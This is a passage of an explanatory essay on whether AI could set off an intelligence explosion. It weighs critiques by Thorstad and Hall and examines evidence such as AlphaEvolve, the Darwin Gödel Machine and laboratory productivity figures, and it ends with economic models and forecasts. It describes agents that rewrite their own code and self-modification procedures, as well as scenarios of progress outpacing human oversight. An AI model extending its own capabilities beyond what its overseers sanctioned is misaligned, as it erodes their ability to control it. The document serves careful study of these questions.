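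So falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. A critic also has to show that productivity falls too fast for a growing population of AI researchers to compensate. Thorstad's argument is stronger over many rounds of improvement, since r may start above 1 and drop below it as the best ideas run out.

He also argues that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in players' ratings.

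Ratings, though, are a compressed scale. In chess, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers grants that whether his argument works depends on how intelligence is measured, since progress that looks explosive on one scale can look gentle on a logarithmic one.

Using r avoids having to choose a scale for intelligence, because it measures how much AI work a given amount of hardware can do. But it doesn't show how much cleverer the systems become. Software could become a thousand times more efficient, and the resulting systems might still be only moderately cleverer. Under the 2020 scaling formula in an earlier section, a thousandfold increase in effective training compute cuts a model's loss by about 29%.

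Thorstad's remaining points, about physical limits and bottlenecks such as chip factories, are good arguments against any calculation in which hardware doubles in days. They are weaker against software gains on existing hardware, though experiments still compete for that hardware.

### Hall and the ceiling on self-improvement

Good's argument includes a step that is easy to miss. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, grants that people may eventually build an AI equal to a human. That AI could presumably build another equal to itself. But it doesn't follow that either could build something better, let alone that improvement could go on without limit.

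There was evidence for such a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote two programs, AM and Eurisko, that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb. Both made promising starts and then ran out of useful discoveries. Hall notes that attempts to build a machine that kept improving itself had failed for half a century.

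Yet Hall concludes that unlimited learning is possible, because science as a whole shows no sign of reaching a limit. Individual scientists may become fixed in their views, but others can start from different assumptions and overturn accepted ideas. If developers can build an AI equal to a human scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall therefore expects the loop to begin only when many AI systems can work at the level of research scientists, which would make the take-off slower than some people feared.

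Two of his reasons for expecting delay look weaker now. He thought running one human-level AI would occupy one of the world's largest supercomputers, so a community of them would be very expensive, but developers can now run thousands of copies of a leading model at once. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which AI became useful. His main condition still stands, because a thousand copies of a system that can't do original research may not amount to a scientific community, however cheap they are.

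### Explosion or burst

A process can accelerate for a while, level off and still change things enormously. Some supporters of the argument overlook this and write as if growth would have to continue without limit, while some critics assume that a limit would make it harmless.

Thorstad uses world population to show that even hyperbolic growth can be temporary. The population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed greatly, but the population has still more than doubled since 1960.

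The same thing could happen on a much larger scale with software. Suppose r is 2 for the first ten doublings, and the first takes a year. The ten take 3.3 years altogether, and the last takes 16 days. Suppose r then drops to 0.5 because the best ideas have run out. The next doubling takes about 78 days, and every one after that takes twice as long as the one before. By the time progress slows, the same hardware can do a thousand times as much AI work as it could at the start.

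The potential size of a burst depends on how far current software is from the best possible, which nobody knows. The human brain is some evidence that software could improve, at least in how much it can learn from limited data. Chalmers argues that even if human minds were close to the best possible design, speed and numbers alone could produce something not far short of superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years.

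One second is too ambitious, because at 10,000 times human speed, five years of thinking would take more than four hours. The project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. But a group that could do five years of a brilliant team's thinking in an afternoon would outpace people at any work that depends mainly on thought, even without an endless intelligence explosion.

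## Do AI systems already improve AI, and do the gains compound?

AI systems already help design chips, speed up training and write much of the code at leading laboratories. The measured gains in real AI development are mostly small, though. A calculation from September 2026 suggests that these gains don't yet feed back strongly enough for progress to accelerate by itself, but its inputs are so uncertain that it could be wrong.

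The cases differ in how much of the improvement loop they close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests testing whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. AI can do more and more of the work without passing this test. The loop has not closed if a model writes most of its successor's code but the successor is no better at AI research.

### A chip designed with AI's help

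OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is only a limited example of AI helping to improve AI. OpenAI reports that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI and its partner Broadcom say they took nine months to reach tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time as two to three years.

AI shouldn't get all the credit for the difference. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI, and according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas.

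Jalapeño also runs finished models and doesn't train new ones, so it helps the next model only indirectly, by making AI research assistants cheaper to run. Even that help takes time, because in August 2026 OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve

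Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary search, and Google has used it to speed up the training of the models it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
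3. Google's Gemini models suggest changes. A fast model produces many ideas, and a stronger, slower one produces fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and scores it, starting with cheap tests so that bad ideas fail early.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the process repeats.

AlphaEvolve works like natural selection, except that a language model proposes the mutations. The model can read the program, see what has worked before and make several coordinated changes at once, which biological evolution can't do. Each change still has to pass a test, so nobody has to trust the model's judgement. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when they gave it the same starting program every time, so it benefits from building on earlier versions. It also did better with stronger language models.

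AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has helped speed up Gemini's own training. It improved a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies matrices during that training. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing their size. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The gain is small because the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, as the two figures imply. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5% (Amdahl's law). If AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress.

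The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimising a kernel from months to days, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says "weeks" rather than months. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, but other design software later caught the same problem independently.

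By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache in two days, work that had previously taken people months. Both claims come from Google, and they don't establish how much faster its AI research has become overall.

AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic way to score its solutions. A computer can time a kernel in seconds, but nobody can write a function that reliably determines whether a new research direction is worth a year's work.

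### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change will help. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. This agent reads records of its attempts at programming tasks, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Some of these worse versions later lead to better ones, so keeping them helps the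 search avoid getting stuck on a local peak, as an evolving population can.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the process of making changes could not itself improve. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is direct evidence that gains can compound, at least for a while.

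Several facts limit what this result shows. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very basic agent, and the best SWE-bench agent was only about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks also inflates the chosen agent's score. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the chosen agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full set. That was still more than double the original agent's 14.2%.

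The main limitation is that the agents could change only the code around the language model. The model itself (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run) and the procedure for choosing which agents to improve stayed fixed. Training a new model would have been expensive, and the experiment already took about two weeks. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent and 59.5% with the improved one.

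Later systems give the AI control over more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a task.

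### What the laboratories report

Laboratories' published measures of their own work have risen steeply. Anthropic tests whether its models can speed up code that trains a language model. It reports that they made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. It also says the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In September, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still decide what to work on.

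None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Code that can be made 52 times faster was far from optimal, whereas AlphaEvolve worked on training code that experts had already tuned, and saved 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. And an intern who completes every assignment may not speed up a discovery if something else was holding it up.

Estimates of how much more productive AI makes researchers are also unreliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic staff who estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them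 about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging its effect on their own work.

Other evidence suggests that AI research as a whole has not sped up nearly as much as the individual tasks within it. In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing little improvement in 2026.

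In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. But the outcome fits the pattern in the laboratories' own figures, in that AI did well at carrying out the research and worse at producing results experts would accept.

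### How large are the returns to research?

Whether gains compound depends partly on r, the returns to research. When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1.

Neither growth rate is certain. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so tripling is a reasonable estimate for research effort. But estimates of efficiency growth vary much more, partly because some cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the later stages too. If effort triples each year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected give these values:

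| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Forethought researchers allowed for a similarly wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, in a 2025 model of a software-driven explosion. In the simple model where doubling efficiency doubles research, this range covers both a rapid slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

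The tenfold estimate may also overstate r, because research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, r would be back to 1.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

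r × a × b > 1

Here a is the proportional increase in research effort when AI capability rises by one point, and b is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

The value of b, about 6.5, comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation, assuming that better software has the same effect as more computation. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15% per point.

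The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If the Anthropic staff were right that Claude made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48%, and progress would slow unless people kept adding researchers or computers.

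Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and point out that research needs more than labour. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending, and a laboratory can replace some computing with labour while the share spent on each stays the same. Making its staff four times as productive would then raise total research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point.

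The loop may also be stronger than the calculation suggests. The 9% is an average, and newer models seem to help more per point than older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain over those 8 would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. A higher r would also lower the threshold, to about 7% per point if r is 2.1, as the highest estimate in the table implies.

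Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This seems right, although their calculation is more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for settling the question. They found almost no evidence about a, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI for their own research.

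The calculation also leaves out reinvested revenue. Better AI can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help make better AI. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI supplied a million more researchers but no more chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

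How serious this problem would be depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power fairly well. If it is close to zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from how laboratories responded when the relative prices of labour and computing changed. If laboratories buy much more computing per researcher when its relative price falls, computing is probably a good substitute for researchers.

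Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, thinking and computing were strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen without many more chips. The other version accounted for experiments at the scale of the leading models, which need more computing as those models grow. In that version, the elasticity of substitution was close to zero, so more thinking alone would achieve little.

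The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models or have to test their ideas at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and research computing, so their estimates can't show which version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

There is some evidence that scale matters. Much of the past improvement in algorithms has paid off mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean:

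C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI system's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and the computing used to train it, T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until T also increases. A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers could therefore be unable to use their ideas if it lacked the computing for training.

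But this may not always be true of algorithms. Laboratories have kept making their training runs larger, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If they couldn't get more chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve AI without additional chips. It is unknown whether they would find enough of these methods.

A randomised trial would be the best way to find out how far thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

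### Tasks that AI can't do

A shortage of human work could also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical model from October 2026, distinguishes two ways better AI could help research. It could do more work with the same chips, or do tasks that previously only people could do. In the model, extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. So if AI can write code but can't choose a good research question, enabling it to write a thousand times more code with the same chips will soon stop helping. Progress then depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which would make acceleration harder.

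Uneven abilities could also cause a temporary burst of progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, cutting its cost to zero would only halve the total cost. Some processes also have a natural limit. A kernel that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities whose results a program can check quickly, such as optimising code and doing mathematics, than in broad ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at making AI software more efficient while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

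### How long does each round take?

A strong feedback loop can still be slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models make growth to infinity look easier than it is, because they leave out the time each round of the loop takes. Such growth would require the rounds to keep getting shorter with no minimum length, as in the speed explosion, but training a leading model takes weeks or months.

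Growth could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes a month, and ability doubles in the first round, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on. After ten rounds, ability would be about 40 million times its starting level, compared with about 1,000 times if it had doubled each month. A minimum round length prevents ability from reaching infinity by any date, but it doesn't guarantee that progress will be slow enough for anyone to keep up with.

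Rounds of improvement vary widely in length across the existing cases. An AlphaEvolve project can take days, and the Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, but neither included training a new language model. Training one would make each round much slower, though it might also make each round's gain much larger.

### What people expect

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they are about different events. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that growth in "effective compute" (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of the software) would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor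 without help.

Even if Clark is right, progress might not accelerate, because a system might build its successor no faster than people would. AI companies also have a commercial interest in people believing that their models will soon do this, but Clark's prediction is specific enough for others to check.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI progress. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. If that happens, the pace of AI research would depend much less on how many people can carry out experiments and more on how many experiments the available chips can run.
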